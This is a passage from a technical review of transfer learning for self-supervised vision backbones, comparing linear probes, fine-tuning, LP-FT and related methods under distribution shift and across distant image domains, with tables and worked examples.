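| ImageNet | A | CLIP | 27.8 | 45.7 |

In Living-17, for example, the class "bear" contains black bears and sloth bears during training, and brown bears and polar bears in the shifted test. The head is trained without polar bears, but the MoCo-v2 backbone was pretrained on ImageNet images that included them, without using the labels.

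Fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy on in-distribution images, compared with 82.9% for the linear probe. On shifted images, fine-tuning averaged 59.3% and the probe 66.2%. The probe was more accurate on eight of the ten shifted datasets. The exceptions were CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2, whose creators were trying to reproduce the original data.

Most of the seven-point OOD gap comes from CLIP. On the five shifts with CLIP backbones, the probe averages 62.4% and fine-tuning 49.5%. On the five with self-supervised backbones, the averages are 70.0% and 69.0%, or 66.8% and 63.2% without CIFAR-10.1. The two groups use different datasets, which could explain this, but Kumar and colleagues also compared ResNet-50 backbones on Living-17, where the probe beat fine-tuning by 11.3 points with CLIP and 4.4 with MoCo-v2. For self-supervised models, the probe's OOD advantage is real but modest in these experiments.

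Either method is far better than no pretraining. A network trained from scratch on Living-17 reached 92.4% on familiar subtypes and 58.2% on new ones, where fine-tuning scored nearly 20 points higher.

Kumar and colleagues then tried LP-FT, which trains a linear probe first and then fine-tunes the whole network. It averaged 85.7% ID and 68.9% OOD, better than either method alone, and the probing step adds little compute. On STL it reached 90.7%, well above both the probe and fine-tuning. It trailed fine-tuning on familiar FMoW images, with 51.8% against 56.5%, and was 0.9 points behind the probe on the new subtypes of Entity-30, which is within the variation between runs.

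Better ID accuracy doesn't explain LP-FT's gain on STL. At checkpoints where LP-FT and ordinary fine-tuning both scored 97.2% on CIFAR-10, LP-FT scored 90.2% on STL and fine-tuning scored 81.8%. This comparison is cleaner than one with a fitted baseline because the two networks share a backbone, a pretraining set and an ID accuracy.

### Why the features come apart

The explanation that Kumar and colleagues propose is feature distortion: fine-tuning changes the features of images like the training images and leaves others closer to where they were, so one head can no longer serve both. They prove it for a model simple enough to analyse. An input $x$ is a list of numbers, the backbone is a matrix $B$ that turns it into $k$ features, and the head is a vector $v$, so the prediction is $v^\top Bx$. With the training inputs as the rows of $X$ and the right answers in $Y$, the squared loss has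 this gradient with respect to the backbone:

$$\nabla_B L = 2\,v\,(XB^\top v - Y)^\top X$$

If a direction $u$ is at right angles to every training input, then $Xu = 0$. The gradient times $u$ is also zero, so training never changes $Bu$. The backbone can therefore change only in the directions that the training data span, while changes to the head affect every input.

A model with two input dimensions and one feature can show the damage. Suppose the right answer is the sum of the input's two numbers, so the true weights are $(1, 1)$. Suppose pretraining also went perfectly and left the backbone at $(1,1)/\sqrt2$. The only training input is $(1, 0)$, with answer 1. Any predictor with weights $(1, c)$ fits it, and $c$ determines how well the predictor does on unfamiliar inputs whose second number isn't zero.

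A linear probe can change only $v$. It needs $0.71v = 1$, so $v = 1.41$, and the predictor is $(1, 1)$, which is right everywhere.

Fine-tuning from a head of zero changes $v$ and the backbone's first number $B_1$ together. Writing $r = vB_1 - 1$ for the current error, and taking very small steps,

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = -2rB_1, \qquad \frac{dB_1}{dt} = -2rv$$

so $v^2$ and $B_1^2$ grow at the same rate, and $v^2 - B_1^2$ keeps its starting value of $-\tfrac12$. Training ends when $vB_1 = 1$, and the two conditions together give $B_1 = 1.13$ and $v = 0.88$. The second number of the backbone is still 0.71, so the predictor ends at $(1, 0.62)$. For the input $(0, 1)$ it returns 0.62 instead of 1. Stopping early would be worse, because $v$ climbs steadily from 0 to 0.88 and never gets near 1.41.

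How bad the result is depends on the head's starting value. A head that starts at 3 ends with the predictor $(1, 2.08)$, and one that starts at −1 ends with $(1, -0.80)$, which has the wrong sign on the second axis. All of these predictors fit the training input perfectly. LP-FT starts the head at 1.41, where the training error is already zero, so fine-tuning changes nothing and the predictor stays at $(1, 1)$.

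The general theorem puts a floor under the OOD error at every moment of fine-tuning:

$$\sqrt{L_{\mathrm{ood}}} \;\ge\; \sqrt{\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)}\left(\frac{\cos\theta}{\sqrt{k}}\cdot\frac{\min(\varphi,\ \varphi^2/\lVert w_\star\rVert)}{(1+\lVert w_\star\rVert)^2} - \epsilon\right)$$

Here $\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)$ measures how strongly the shifted inputs cover their least-covered direction, and $w_\star$ is the true weight vector. $\theta$ is the largest angle between the directions the features respond to and the directions missing from the training data. The head's initial misalignment $\varphi$ is defined by $\varphi^2 = |(v_0^\top v_\star)^2 - (v_\star^\top v_\star)^2|$, where $v_0$ is the starting head and $v_\star$ the ideal one, and $\epsilon$ bounds how far the pretrained features are from ideal. In the two-dimensional example with a zero head, $\cos\theta = 0.71$, $\varphi = 2$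 and $\epsilon = 0$. If the shifted inputs cover both axes equally, the lower bound is 0.24 and the true value is 0.38.

### When the premises fail

The theorem is informative only when $\epsilon$ is small, that is, when the features are good. In the example, rotating the pretrained backbone by about eight degrees, from $(0.71, 0.71)$ to $(0.6, 0.8)$, is enough to put fine-tuning slightly closer to the truth than the probe: the probe ends at $(1, 1.33)$ and fine-tuning from zero ends at $(1, 0.73)$. LP-FT would have the same error as the probe, since the probe already fits the training input. Rotating the backbone the other way, to $(0.8, 0.6)$, makes the probe more accurate again, at $(1, 0.75)$ against $(1, 0.51)$ for fine-tuning. With imperfect features, the theory doesn't determine which method does better.

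Experiments show that feature quality affects how fine-tuning compares with probing. When Kumar and colleagues repeated Living-17 with a MoCo-v1 backbone that was 10 points worse on ImageNet, fine-tuning beat the probe on both familiar subtypes (96% to 92%) and new ones (71% to 66%). Huang, Tian and colleagues (2025) report a larger reversal in *Directional Gradient Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*. They trained a ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet with MoCo-v3, on DomainNet's photographs and tested it on sketches, paintings, infographics and clip art. The probe averaged 26.6% on these shifted styles, and fine-tuning averaged 34.5%.

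On DomainNet with CLIP, the probe had led by 24 points. Kumar and colleagues anticipated the difference. They chose CLIP because ImageNet pretraining alone gives poor features for DomainNet, and they did not expect a probe to win with poor features. The two experiments also trained on different styles and different numbers of classes.

The linear model is a bigger simplification because its features for unfamiliar directions do not move at all, whereas real ones do. On Living-17, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of shifted images by 0.0167, about 89% as far. The difference is in the predicted direction, as it was in nine of ten such comparisons, but an 11% gap is weak evidence that fine-tuning separates the two groups' features. The stronger evidence is that LP-FT moved the features about 20 times less and scored better. *A Closer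 Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) also reports that, on DomainNet, greater distortion went with larger drops in the model's overall performance. In federated learning, many clients train a shared model without pooling their data.

The proof for LP-FT is narrower still. It assumes perfect features, in which case the probe is already right and fine-tuning does nothing, so the proof can't explain why LP-FT beat the probe by 5.6 points on STL.

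*Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) studies a case that the linear theory leaves out, where the new task needs a feature that pretraining never learned. A linear probe can't express the missing feature, so it puts the wrong weights on the old ones to compensate. Fine-tuning then has to correct those weights, which also changes the old features. In a simulation with 20 known features, one new one and 4,000 training examples, LP-FT did well for the first epochs and then got worse, ending with about as much distortion as ordinary fine-tuning.

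Two other methods kept the old features and learned the new one. One trains the backbone much more slowly than the head, and the other, L2-SP, penalises the distance between the weights and their starting values. These gains were measured on new data from the training distribution, so the simulation is evidence about overfitting, not distribution shift.

Kumar and colleagues had tried similar remedies on real images, and LP-FT did best. On the new subtypes of Living-17, it reached 82.6% accuracy, compared with 80.4% for a head learning rate ten times the backbone's and 80.0% for a distance penalty. The two sets of results may be compatible, since a backbone pretrained on ImageNet probably needs few new features to recognise ImageNet's animals. *Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025) found that LP-FT often lowered accuracy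 when labels were scarce.

### Staying near the starting weights

Averaging is a cheap way to keep some of the pretrained network. WiSE-FT, from *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021), fine-tunes from weights $\theta_0$ to weights $\theta_1$ and then uses

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. For CLIP this beat earlier methods by 4 to 6 points under shift while keeping or improving the fine-tuned model's ImageNet accuracy. CLIP makes this easy because its text encoder can build a head from the class names, so $\theta_0$ is already a working classifier. A self-supervised backbone has no such head, and a linear probe would have to take its place.

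Model soups average several networks fine-tuned with different settings. In *Model soups* (2022), averages of CLIP models did better than any point on the WiSE-FT path from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_1$, and mixing in some of the starting weights improved results further under shift. *Model Stock* (2024) proposes a geometric explanation for both results. Weights from different fine-tuning runs scatter around a centre that performs better than the individual runs, and averaging moves towards that centre. This fits the measured angles between weight vectors but doesn't explain why the centre should perform well on shifted images. *Self-Soupervision* (2026) extends the idea to self-supervised learning. Between pretraining and fine-tuning, it adds label-free training runs with different losses, so the averaged networks differ in more than their supervised settings.

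DiGraP, the method of Huang and colleagues, intervenes during training instead. At each step it compares the gradient of the task loss, $g_1$, with the displacement from the pretrained weights, $g_2 = \theta - \theta_0$. If $g_1 \cdot g_2$ is negative, an ordinary step would take the weights further from where they started, and DiGraP removes part of that component:

$$g = g_1 - \omega\,\frac{g_1\cdot g_2}{\lVert g_2\rVert^2}\,g_2$$

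Suppose the weights have moved by $(1, 0)$ and the gradient is $(-2, 1)$. An ordinary step goes in the direction $(2, -1)$, which moves the weights further out along the first axis. With $\omega = 1$, the gradient becomes $(0, 1)$, so the step changes only the second weight. The strength $\omega$ starts at 0, so the network can fit the task freely at first, and the method then learns a separate $\omega$ for each layer.

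In the MoCo-v3 test on DomainNet, DiGraP averaged 38.0% on the shifted styles, compared with 36.8% for LP-FT, 36.2% for L2-SP and 34.5% for plain fine-tuning. On familiar photographs, all four were within about 1.5 points of each other. DiGraP's 1.2-point lead over LP-FT on the shifted styles is small compared with the 10-point gap between LP-FT and the probe.

### Is it where the network looks?

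Fine-tuning starts from the whole pretrained network, so it is hard to tell which part makes the result robust. One candidate is attention, the weights that set how much each patch in a vision transformer takes from every other patch. In *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, Ponnock (2026) trained small transformers on 100 ImageNet classes in three ways: from scratch, by fine-tuning an MAE model, and from random weights with an extra loss that trained the network to copy the MAE model's attention but nothing else from it. The copying worked, as these networks' attention ended about 97 times closer to the MAE model's than the fine-tuned networks' attention did.

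Ponnock measured robustness as OOD accuracy divided by ID accuracy, averaged over four ImageNet variants. The paper calls this ratio effective robustness, but it involves no fitted baseline. The fine-tuned networks kept about 0.49 of their accuracy. The copying networks kept less, by 0.058, 0.032 and 0.018 in three runs. But these runs had stopped at different times, because the stopping rule ended training once ID accuracy levelled off. When Ponnock let all three finish, the gaps shrank to 0.004, 0.001 and 0.011.

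Attention hardly changed during the extra training, so it can't account for the gain. Ponnock also forced different patches to attend to different places, which changed the attention by half the difference between copying and fine-tuned networks. Robustness did not detectably change, although with three runs per setting an effect of a few points could have gone unnoticed. Ponnock concludes that the shortfall is consistent with a difference in features. This is an argument by elimination, and little of the shortfall remains once training finishes.

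The stopping rule is the more useful lesson for comparing fine-tuning methods, because a rule based on ID accuracy can end training while OOD accuracy is still improving. Kumar and colleagues checked for this by repeating their comparison with the stopping points and settings that gave the best OOD accuracy. Fine-tuning then reached only 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for the probe, and the ranking of the two methods changed only on FMoW.

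### DINOv3 on small datasets

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a backbone by freezing each chosen weight matrix and adding to it the product of two thin, trainable matrices. For a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix and a rank of 32, this means training 65,536 numbers instead of about a million.

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *DINOv3 Beats Specialized Detectors*, used DINOv3 to find the altered pixels in manipulated photographs. They measured F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and balances the altered pixels a model finds against its false alarms. With a large mixture of training sets, the DINOv3 model with 300 million weights averaged 0.826 after full fine-tuning and 0.847 with LoRA. The gap was wider with only 5,123 training images, where full fine-tuning scored 0.221, 0.110 and 0.681 for the small, medium and large models, and LoRA at rank 64 scored 0.502, 0.613 and 0.774.

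Yu and colleagues suggest that full fine-tuning overwrote the pretrained features. For the two smaller models, a simpler explanation, an unsuitable learning rate, is at least as likely. Every run used the same rate, $3 \times 10^{-4}$, and the smaller models trained unstably and peaked early. They also reached F1 scores of only 0.209 and 0.078 on CASIAv1, the test set most like the training data, where overwriting the pretrained features should do little harm.

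The large model fits the distortion account better. Full fine-tuning lowered its score by only 0.021 on CASIAv1 but by 0.142 on IMD2020, which comes from a different source. Yu and colleagues picked checkpoints by average test score, so the scores are all somewhat inflated, but it's hard to see how that would make the loss so much larger on the less familiar images.

Full fine-tuning can also do worse than LoRA on familiar data. In *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of DINOv2 for Large-Scale Font Classification* (2026), which used about 575 training images for each of 394 fonts, full fine-tuning scored 93.4% and LoRA 98.7%. Longer training raised the full fine-tuning score to 95.9%. The paper attributes the gap to overfitting, and its loss curves support that explanation.

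With more data, full fine-tuning can outperform LoRA. On three chest X-ray collections, *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) found that full fine-tuning of a DINOv3 transformer scored 4.1 to 5.1 points higher than LoRA in area under the ROC curve. Sometimes LoRA matches full fine-tuning, as *DinoDental* (2026) found for detecting disease on panoramic dental X-rays. Fine-tuned detectors raise further questions because their heads are much larger than a linear classifier.

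Frozen features are not always the safer choice under shift. *DINOFAS* (2026) tests whether a system can tell a live face from a photograph or video of one, on datasets other than those it trained on. The average of the false acceptance and false rejection rates was 24.6% for a frozen DINOv3 model and 10.9% after fine-tuning with LoRA. For DINOv2, it fell from 22.6% to 13.1%, so fine-tuning reversed the ranking of the two backbones.

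## Transfer to new classes and distant image domains

Most of the shifts so far kept ImageNet's classes and changed the images. People who reuse a backbone often have classes that ImageNet lacks, or images from a microscope or an X-ray machine, along with labels from the new domain to train a head on. The head is then tested on the kind of images it was trained on, and only the backbone faces a shift. Nobody can try every published backbone on every new dataset, so it matters whether ImageNet accuracy is a good guide for choosing one.

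Ericsson and colleagues tested this on 40 tasks with their thirteen self-supervised ResNet-50s and one supervised baseline.

### Classification with plenty of labels

Eleven of the datasets have between 2,000 and 75,000 training images, covering aircraft models, car models, textures, flowers, food, pets, scenes and general objects. Ericsson and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each backbone's frozen features, and separately fine-tuned each backbone for 5,000 steps. The table gives accuracy (%) for six of the fourteen backbones. DeepCluster-v2 is a clustering method closely related to SwAV.

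| Backbone | ImageNet | 11 datasets, frozen | 11 datasets, fine-tuned | Aircraft, frozen | Aircraft, fine-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepCluster-v2 | 75.2 | 78.9 | 85.6 | 54.5 | 82.5 |
| SwAV | 75.3 | 78.0 | 85.3 | 54.0 | 83.1 |
| BYOL | 74.3 | 77.0 | 84.0 | 53.9 | 79.5 |
| SimCLR-v2 | 71.7 | 75.1 | 80.5 | 46.4 | 78.7 |
| MoCo-v2 | 71.1 | 72.3 | 77.7 | 41.8 | 79.9 |
| Supervised | 77.2 | 73.8 | 84.6 | 43.6 | 83.5 |

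With frozen features, DeepCluster-v2 beat the supervised baseline on every dataset except Pets, whose breeds overlap heavily with ImageNet's dog and cat classes. Its lead averages about five points overall, but 3.6 on the nine datasets other than aircraft and cars. Only four of the thirteen self-supervised backbones had a higher average than the baseline, so the result applies to the best methods of the time, not to self-supervision in general.

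Fine-tuning almost removed the difference. The supervised backbone went from 43.6% to 83.5% on aircraft, the best score of all fourteen, so its poor probe score did not make it a poor starting point. DeepCluster-v2, SwAV and another clustering method, SeLa-v2, still had slightly higher averages. (The paper's text gives SimCLR-v2 as the third, but its table puts SimCLR-v2 four points behind the baseline.)

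With frozen features, the supervised baseline was also less well calibrated than several of the newer backbones. The gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy averaged 10.3 points for the baseline and 8.3 for SwAV. After fine-tuning, the baseline had the smallest gap, at 4.5 points. These figures come from test images similar to those used to train the classification head, so they don't show how well calibrated the models are under distribution shift.

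### Twenty labels per class

The few-shot tests gave a different ranking. In each of 600 episodes per dataset, Ericsson and colleagues drew five classes and 20 labelled images of each. They averaged the features of each class's images to get a centre point, then assigned each of 75 new images to the class with the nearest centre. Random guessing would score 20%.

| Dataset | Supervised | Best self-supervised |
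| --- | --- | --- |
| Cars | 82.7 | 71.0 (BYOL) |
| Aircraft | 68.9 | 62.7 (BYOL) |
| Pets | 98.3 | 95.7 (BYOL) |
| Flowers | 97.0 | 97.9 (BYOL) |
| CropDiseases (diseased leaves) | 93.1 | 96.6 (DeepCluster-v2) |
| EuroSAT (satellite pictures) | 88.4 | 92.0 (DeepCluster-v2) |
| ISIC (skin lesions) | 48.8 | 53.8 (MoCo, 2019) |
| ChestX (chest X-rays) | 29.3 | 31.5 (DeepCluster-v2) |

The supervised backbone did best on eight of the ten datasets of everyday photographs, though its margin on scenes was only 0.02 points. On each of the four datasets far from ImageNet, several self-supervised backbones beat it. The X-ray result is weak, since 31.5% is not much better than guessing.

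On aircraft, the supervised features were eleven points behind DeepCluster-v2's with a linear probe but fourteen ahead in the few-shot test. Scarce labels don't seem to explain the reversal, because the supervised lead over the best self-supervised backbone on aircraft grew from 4.5 points with 5 images per class to 6.3 with 50. On cars, however, it shrank from 14.9 points with 5 images to 11.7 with 20. The few-shot classifier is probably part of the reason. It compares distances to a class centre, which, like voting among nearest neighbours, gives little weight to directions in which the features vary little, whereas a linear probe can magnify them. The supervised features may hold their class information in directions of large variation and the self-supervised ones in directions of small variation.

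Ericsson and colleagues suggest another reason why the supervised probe did poorly on aircraft. They covered up small parts of an image in turn and measured how much the features changed. On one aircraft photograph, the supervised features depended mainly on the sky, while the self-supervised ones depended mainly on the plane. But this is only one photograph, and the supervised features could hardly have won the few-shot aircraft test by six points if they mostly encoded sky.

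### Boxes, surfaces and labelled pixels

For object detection, Ericsson and colleagues attached a standard detector to each backbone and trained it on PASCAL VOC, a set of everyday photographs with 20 kinds of object. They trained each detector twice, once with all but the last block of the backbone's layers frozen and once with everything trainable. They scored the detectors by average precision (AP), which here means mAP averaged over looser and stricter rules for how closely a predicted box must fit the object.

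SimCLR-v2 scored highest with a frozen backbone (55.0) and BYOL with a trainable one (54.9), compared with 52.0 and 53.3 for supervised pretraining. MoCo-v2 scored 54.2 frozen but only 44.7 fine-tuned. Fine-tuning lowered the scores of five of the thirteen self-supervised backbones, so freezing can improve results as well as save compute.

It isn't clear why MoCo-v2 did so badly. All the detectors had the same learning rate, which may not have suited every backbone. But MoCo-v2 also lost eleven points when Ericsson and colleagues fine-tuned it to classify the VOC photographs, and for that test they chose each model's learning rate, though from only four values. Scores certainly depend on the setup, since the original MoCo scored 50.5 here when fine-tuned, but He and colleagues had reported 55.9 for it with a different detector and training setup.

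Two tasks required a prediction for every pixel. SimCLR-v2 was best at estimating which way each surface in an indoor scene faces, with an average error of 28.8 degrees against 33.5 for the supervised baseline. PCL-v1, the worst backbone in the frozen classification tests, came first in semantic segmentation of everyday scenes. Its lead means little, because eight of the thirteen backbones finished within half a point of one another. The supervised baseline was about four points behind them.

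### How far ImageNet accuracy can be trusted

Ericsson and colleagues report that ImageNet accuracy is strongly linked to performance on classification with many labelled examples, and less strongly to performance on detection and pixel-level tasks. The table uses their published scores to give a rough rank correlation between the thirteen self-supervised backbones' ImageNet accuracy and their score on each task. A value of 1 means the two rankings are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated.

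| Task | Rank correlation with ImageNet accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| 11 classification datasets, frozen features | 0.89 |
| Satellite pictures, few-shot | 0.81 |
| Chest X-rays, few-shot | 0.71 |
| Surface direction | 0.55 |
| VOC detection, mostly frozen | 0.50 |
| VOC detection, fine-tuned | 0.27 |
| Segmentation | 0.19 |
| Skin lesions, few-shot | −0.16 |

The detection rows use the looser score, which accepts a box that overlaps the object by half. With only thirteen models, a correlation below about 0.56 could easily be due to chance, so the order of the lower rows is uncertain. The strong correlations are also partly due to training length, since longer training probably helps on most tasks. The five backbones with the lowest ImageNet accuracy trained for 200 epochs, and the others trained for 400 to 1,000.

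Backbones that did better on ImageNet also did better on satellite pictures and X-rays, which look nothing like ImageNet photographs. Distance from ImageNet therefore doesn't seem to explain why ImageNet rankings fail to predict performance on some datasets. On skin lesions, the original MoCo came first although it ranked twelfth of thirteen on ImageNet, and SwAV, the ImageNet leader, came eleventh. Ericsson and colleagues suggest that this is because skin lesions are mostly texture and lack structure. Lost colour information may also play a part. They advise picking the ImageNet leader for recognising structured images, and comparing backbones on the task itself when the images are texture.

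Kotar, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Contrastive Self-Supervised Representation Learning Pipelines*, found a similar pattern with more backbones. They trained heads for 20 tasks on the frozen features of 30 ResNet-50 encoders. ImageNet accuracy predicted success at naming what an image shows, but its correlation with performance on other kinds of task was weaker and sometimes negative. The correlation was most negative for tasks such as counting objects or working out how a camera has moved. These tasks also need one answer per image and use nearly the same head and loss as ImageNet classification, so the form of the output can't explain the negative correlation. A good classifier should give the same answer whether a dog is on the left or the right, and features that ignore such differences are presumably a poor basis for working out how the camera moved.

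Kotar and colleagues also found that at least one self-supervised encoder beat the supervised one on each task except ImageNet, ImageNet-V2 and Pets. That comparison favours self-supervision, because it picks the best of many self-supervised encoders for each task but has only one supervised encoder. Ericsson and colleagues' frozen classification result doesn't have this problem, since one backbone, DeepCluster-v2, won on ten of the eleven datasets.

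### Classes at a measured distance

None of these datasets lets researchers control how new the classes are. Sariyildiz, Kalantidis and colleagues (2020) built the ImageNet-CoG benchmark to provide that control in *Concept Generalization in Visual Representation Learning*. They started from the full ImageNet collection of 21,841 classes and removed the standard 1,000, because the backbones are pretrained on those. They also removed every broader class that contains one of the 1,000 (such as "cat", which contains "tiger cat"), all classes of people, and classes with fewer than 782 images. After further clean-up, 5,146 classes remained.

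They then measured how close each of these is to the standard 1,000 using WordNet, a hierarchy of concepts in which "tiger cat" sits under "cat", "cat" under "feline", and so on. The similarity of two classes $c_1$ and $c_2$ is

$$\mathrm{sim}(c_1,c_2)=\frac{2\,\mathrm{IC}(a)}{\mathrm{IC}(c_1)+\mathrm{IC}(c_2)},\qquad \mathrm{IC}(c)=-\log p(c)$$

where $a$ is the most specific concept that contains both classes, and $p(c)$ is the share of all concepts that fall under $c$. Suppose the hierarchy has 20,000 concepts and neither class has anything beneath it. Each then has an IC of $\ln 20{,}000$, about 9.9. If the closest shared ancestor covers 100 concepts, its IC is 5.3 and the similarity is 0.54. If the ancestor covers half the hierarchy, its IC is 0.69 and the similarity is 0.07. A new class's overall similarity to the standard 1,000 is its similarity to whichever of them is closest.

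Sariyildiz and colleagues ranked the classes this way and split the ranking into five levels of 1,000 classes, from L1 (nearest) to L5 (farthest). Each level has about 1.1 million training images, nearly as many as standard ImageNet. For each level they trained a new linear classifier on frozen features, so only the classifier was trained on the new classes.

"Concept Generalization in Visual Representation Learning" tests 31 models on five levels of classes, from L1, the closest to ImageNet, to L5, the most distant. Every model's accuracy fell at each step away from ImageNet. DINO, SwAV, BYOL, OBoW and SimCLR-v2 beat a supervised ResNet-50 on all five levels, and their advantage grew with distance. On L5, DINO's ResNet-50 was competitive with the best models of any size or type. A larger supervised transformer had the best results overall.

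Supervised models with better ImageNet scores often lost their advantage on new classes. Two supervised transformers about as large as a ResNet-50 were well ahead of it on ImageNet but slightly behind it on L5. Training methods that blend pairs of images and their labels raised ImageNet accuracy but not accuracy on the new classes. Perhaps a network that fits 1,000 labels more closely discards information useful for recognising other classes. That would also explain why self-supervised models, which have no labels to fit, lose less.

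To check whether the far levels simply contained harder classes, Sariyildiz and colleagues fine-tuned the supervised ResNet-50 on each level and compared it with the probe on its frozen features. The probe fell further behind the fine-tuned model as the distance grew, so the frozen features were less suitable for distant classes. WordNet distance is not the same as visual difference, but they reached similar conclusions when they used the classes' written descriptions to measure distance instead.

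The benchmark can no longer test today's largest models on unseen classes. Oquab and colleagues included all of the larger ImageNet collection in DINOv2's pretraining set, so none of the benchmark's five levels is new to the model. Sariyildiz and colleagues had already warned that they could not call the classes unseen for models pretrained on web images.

### Which images to pretrain on

Models are usually pretrained on ImageNet, but a user with a million unlabelled satellite images could pretrain on those instead. In *When Does Contrastive Visual Representation Learning Work?*, Cole, Yang and colleagues (2022) ran SimCLR with a ResNet-50 on a million images from each of four collections: ImageNet, iNat21 (photographs of 10,000 species), Places365 (scenes) and GLC20 (overhead images in 16 classes). They then trained a linear classifier on each collection with each backbone. Scores are accuracy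 (%), except for GLC20, where they are mean average precision.

| Pretraining images | iNat21 | ImageNet | Places365 | GLC20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| iNat21 | 49.3 | 51.9 | 41.6 | 70.7 |
| ImageNet | 37.3 | 64.4 | 48.6 | 71.6 |
| Places365 | 29.2 | 49.1 | 50.1 | 69.3 |
| GLC20 | 18.7 | 37.2 | 32.9 | 76.9 |
| Supervised from scratch, all images | 79.1 | 74.1 | 53.9 | 82.6 |

Pretraining on the same kind of image as the test data gave the best results in every case. Pretraining on ImageNet instead scored 1.5 points lower on scenes, 5.3 lower on satellite-type images and 12 lower on species. ImageNet was the best general-purpose pretraining set, while GLC20 gave the worst features for every domain except its own.

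Mixing domains did not help. Cole and colleagues pooled 250,000 images from each collection, and SimCLR pretrained on the resulting million images scored 41.0% on iNat21, against 45.1% when pretrained on only the 250,000 iNat21 images. Mixing also lowered its score on ImageNet (57.4% against 60.8%) and, barely, on Places365. They suspect that a varied collection makes SimCLR's task too easy, because it can tell a frog from a satellite picture without learning the subtle features needed to tell two frogs apart.

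That account depends on negatives, which DINO-type methods do not use, so it may not apply to them. Siméoni and colleagues found that balancing web images across clusters, which spreads training over more kinds of picture, improved accuracy on iNaturalist. Cole and colleagues had warned that patterns might change with much larger models and datasets.

Kotar and colleagues took a similar approach with 1.3 million images each from ImageNet, Places, frames of action videos and indoor scans. They paired each set with a matching task, such as scene classification for Places. On all four tasks, the best encoder had trained on the matching images. The training method also mattered, and a matching encoder could still lose to an unmatched one. For the video and indoor sets, the task used images from the pretraining collection, so those two pairs test reuse of the same source more than similarity between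 sources. Pretraining on a combination of a quarter of each set again failed to produce an encoder that was good at every task. SwAV and MoCo-v2 learned at least as well from class-imbalanced subsets of ImageNet as from balanced ones of the same size.

Beyond a certain pretraining set size, adding more images of the same kind improves accuracy only slightly. In Cole and colleagues' experiments, cutting the set from a million images to 500,000 usually lowered accuracy by one or two points, and cutting it to 250,000 lowered it by two to four. Going from 250,000 to 50,000 often lowered it by more than ten further points. A hospital with half a million scans could therefore pretrain a ResNet-50 this way and get accuracy close to what a larger collection would give.

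The quality of pretraining images can matter more than their quantity. Cole and colleagues pretrained models on degraded ImageNet photographs, then trained and tested the linear classifier on undamaged images. Halving the resolution lowered SimCLR's accuracy by about 15 points and quartering it by about 34, while supervised pretraining lost far less. Salt-and-pepper noise and heavy JPEG compression did SimCLR much less harm. These results are a concern for pretraining on camera-trap or medical images, although the size of the loss may be particular to SimCLR, which already trains on small crops.

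### Fine-grained classes

The gap between SimCLR and supervision is largest in the iNat21 column, at 30 points. BYOL narrowed it only to about 25. To see where the errors were, Cole and colleagues rescored the same predictions at coarser levels of the biological hierarchy. SimCLR and the supervised model did about equally well at the kingdom level (plants, animals and so on), but the gap widened with each finer level down to species. ImageNet and Places365 showed a smaller version of the same pattern.

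Cole and colleagues propose that contrastive training groups images by overall appearance. The marks that distinguish two warbler species are small, and SimCLR can usually be trained to separate one photograph from thousands of others without using them. Colour distortion may also erase useful cues, but Cole and colleagues doubt that it fully explains the gap, because the gap also appears on ImageNet, the dataset the distortions were designed for.

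Cole and colleagues' result seems to contradict that of Ericsson and colleagues, whose self-supervised backbones did best on aircraft and car models, but the two studies used different supervised baselines. Ericsson and colleagues' baseline was trained on ImageNet's labels, which don't distinguish one airliner from another. Cole and colleagues' baseline had all its weights trained on the species labels, while SimCLR's features stayed frozen. A user with 2.7 million labelled species photographs is better off training on the labels. A user with a few thousand aircraft photographs has to rely on pretrained features, and the self-supervised ones did better on aircraft under a linear probe.

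Newer self-supervised models have largely closed the gap with supervised models in species classification. The model that Siméoni and colleagues pretrained on retrieved web images reached 86.0% on iNaturalist 2021, compared with 79.1% for Cole and colleagues' supervised ResNet-50. The newer model is also larger and better trained, and its pretraining images probably included many more animals and plants. Even so, a frozen self-supervised backbone can now separate thousands of species, so the coarse bias that Cole and colleagues described does not look like an inherent limit of self-supervision.

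### Satellites, cells and X-rays

For satellite images, whether general features are enough depends on how hard the classes are to tell apart. Odonnat and colleagues' DINOv3 probe already separates EuroSAT's ten classes almost perfectly, so pretraining on satellite images could add very little there. On GLC20, which left more room for improvement, pretraining on a million satellite images beat pretraining on a million ImageNet images by five points. *Less Is More* showed, using selected subsets, that the choice of satellite images also matters.

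The evidence on microscopy is less clear. The same DINOv3 model failed almost completely on the cell images of RxRx1, but without a score for a backbone pretrained on cells, we cannot tell how much of that failure comes from the features. Shi and colleagues' tests on Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue slides, included no backbone pretrained on photographs, so the opposite comparison is missing there.

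The most thorough recent test uses chest X-rays. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2026) covers 816,183 X-rays in seven collections, six of them from mostly adult patients. The researchers fine-tuned a vision transformer and ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, each with just under 90 million weights. Each model started from either supervised ImageNet or DINOv3 weights, and the transformer was also tested with DINOv2 weights. The score is the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that an X-ray with a given finding ranks above one without it, given as a percentage, so 50 is no better than guessing.

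At the usual input size of 224 by 224 pixels, DINOv3 had no consistent advantage over DINOv2. At 512 by 512, the DINOv3 transformer beat the DINOv2 transformer on all six adult collections, by 0.4 to 1.3 points. ConvNeXt with DINOv3 weights scored highest on all six, but it led ConvNeXt with ImageNet weights by less than a point on each. Scores for small, localised findings improved most with the higher resolution, while scores for large ones such as an enlarged heart hardly changed. Increasing the input size to 1,024 pixels gave a significant gain in only two of fifteen comparisons.

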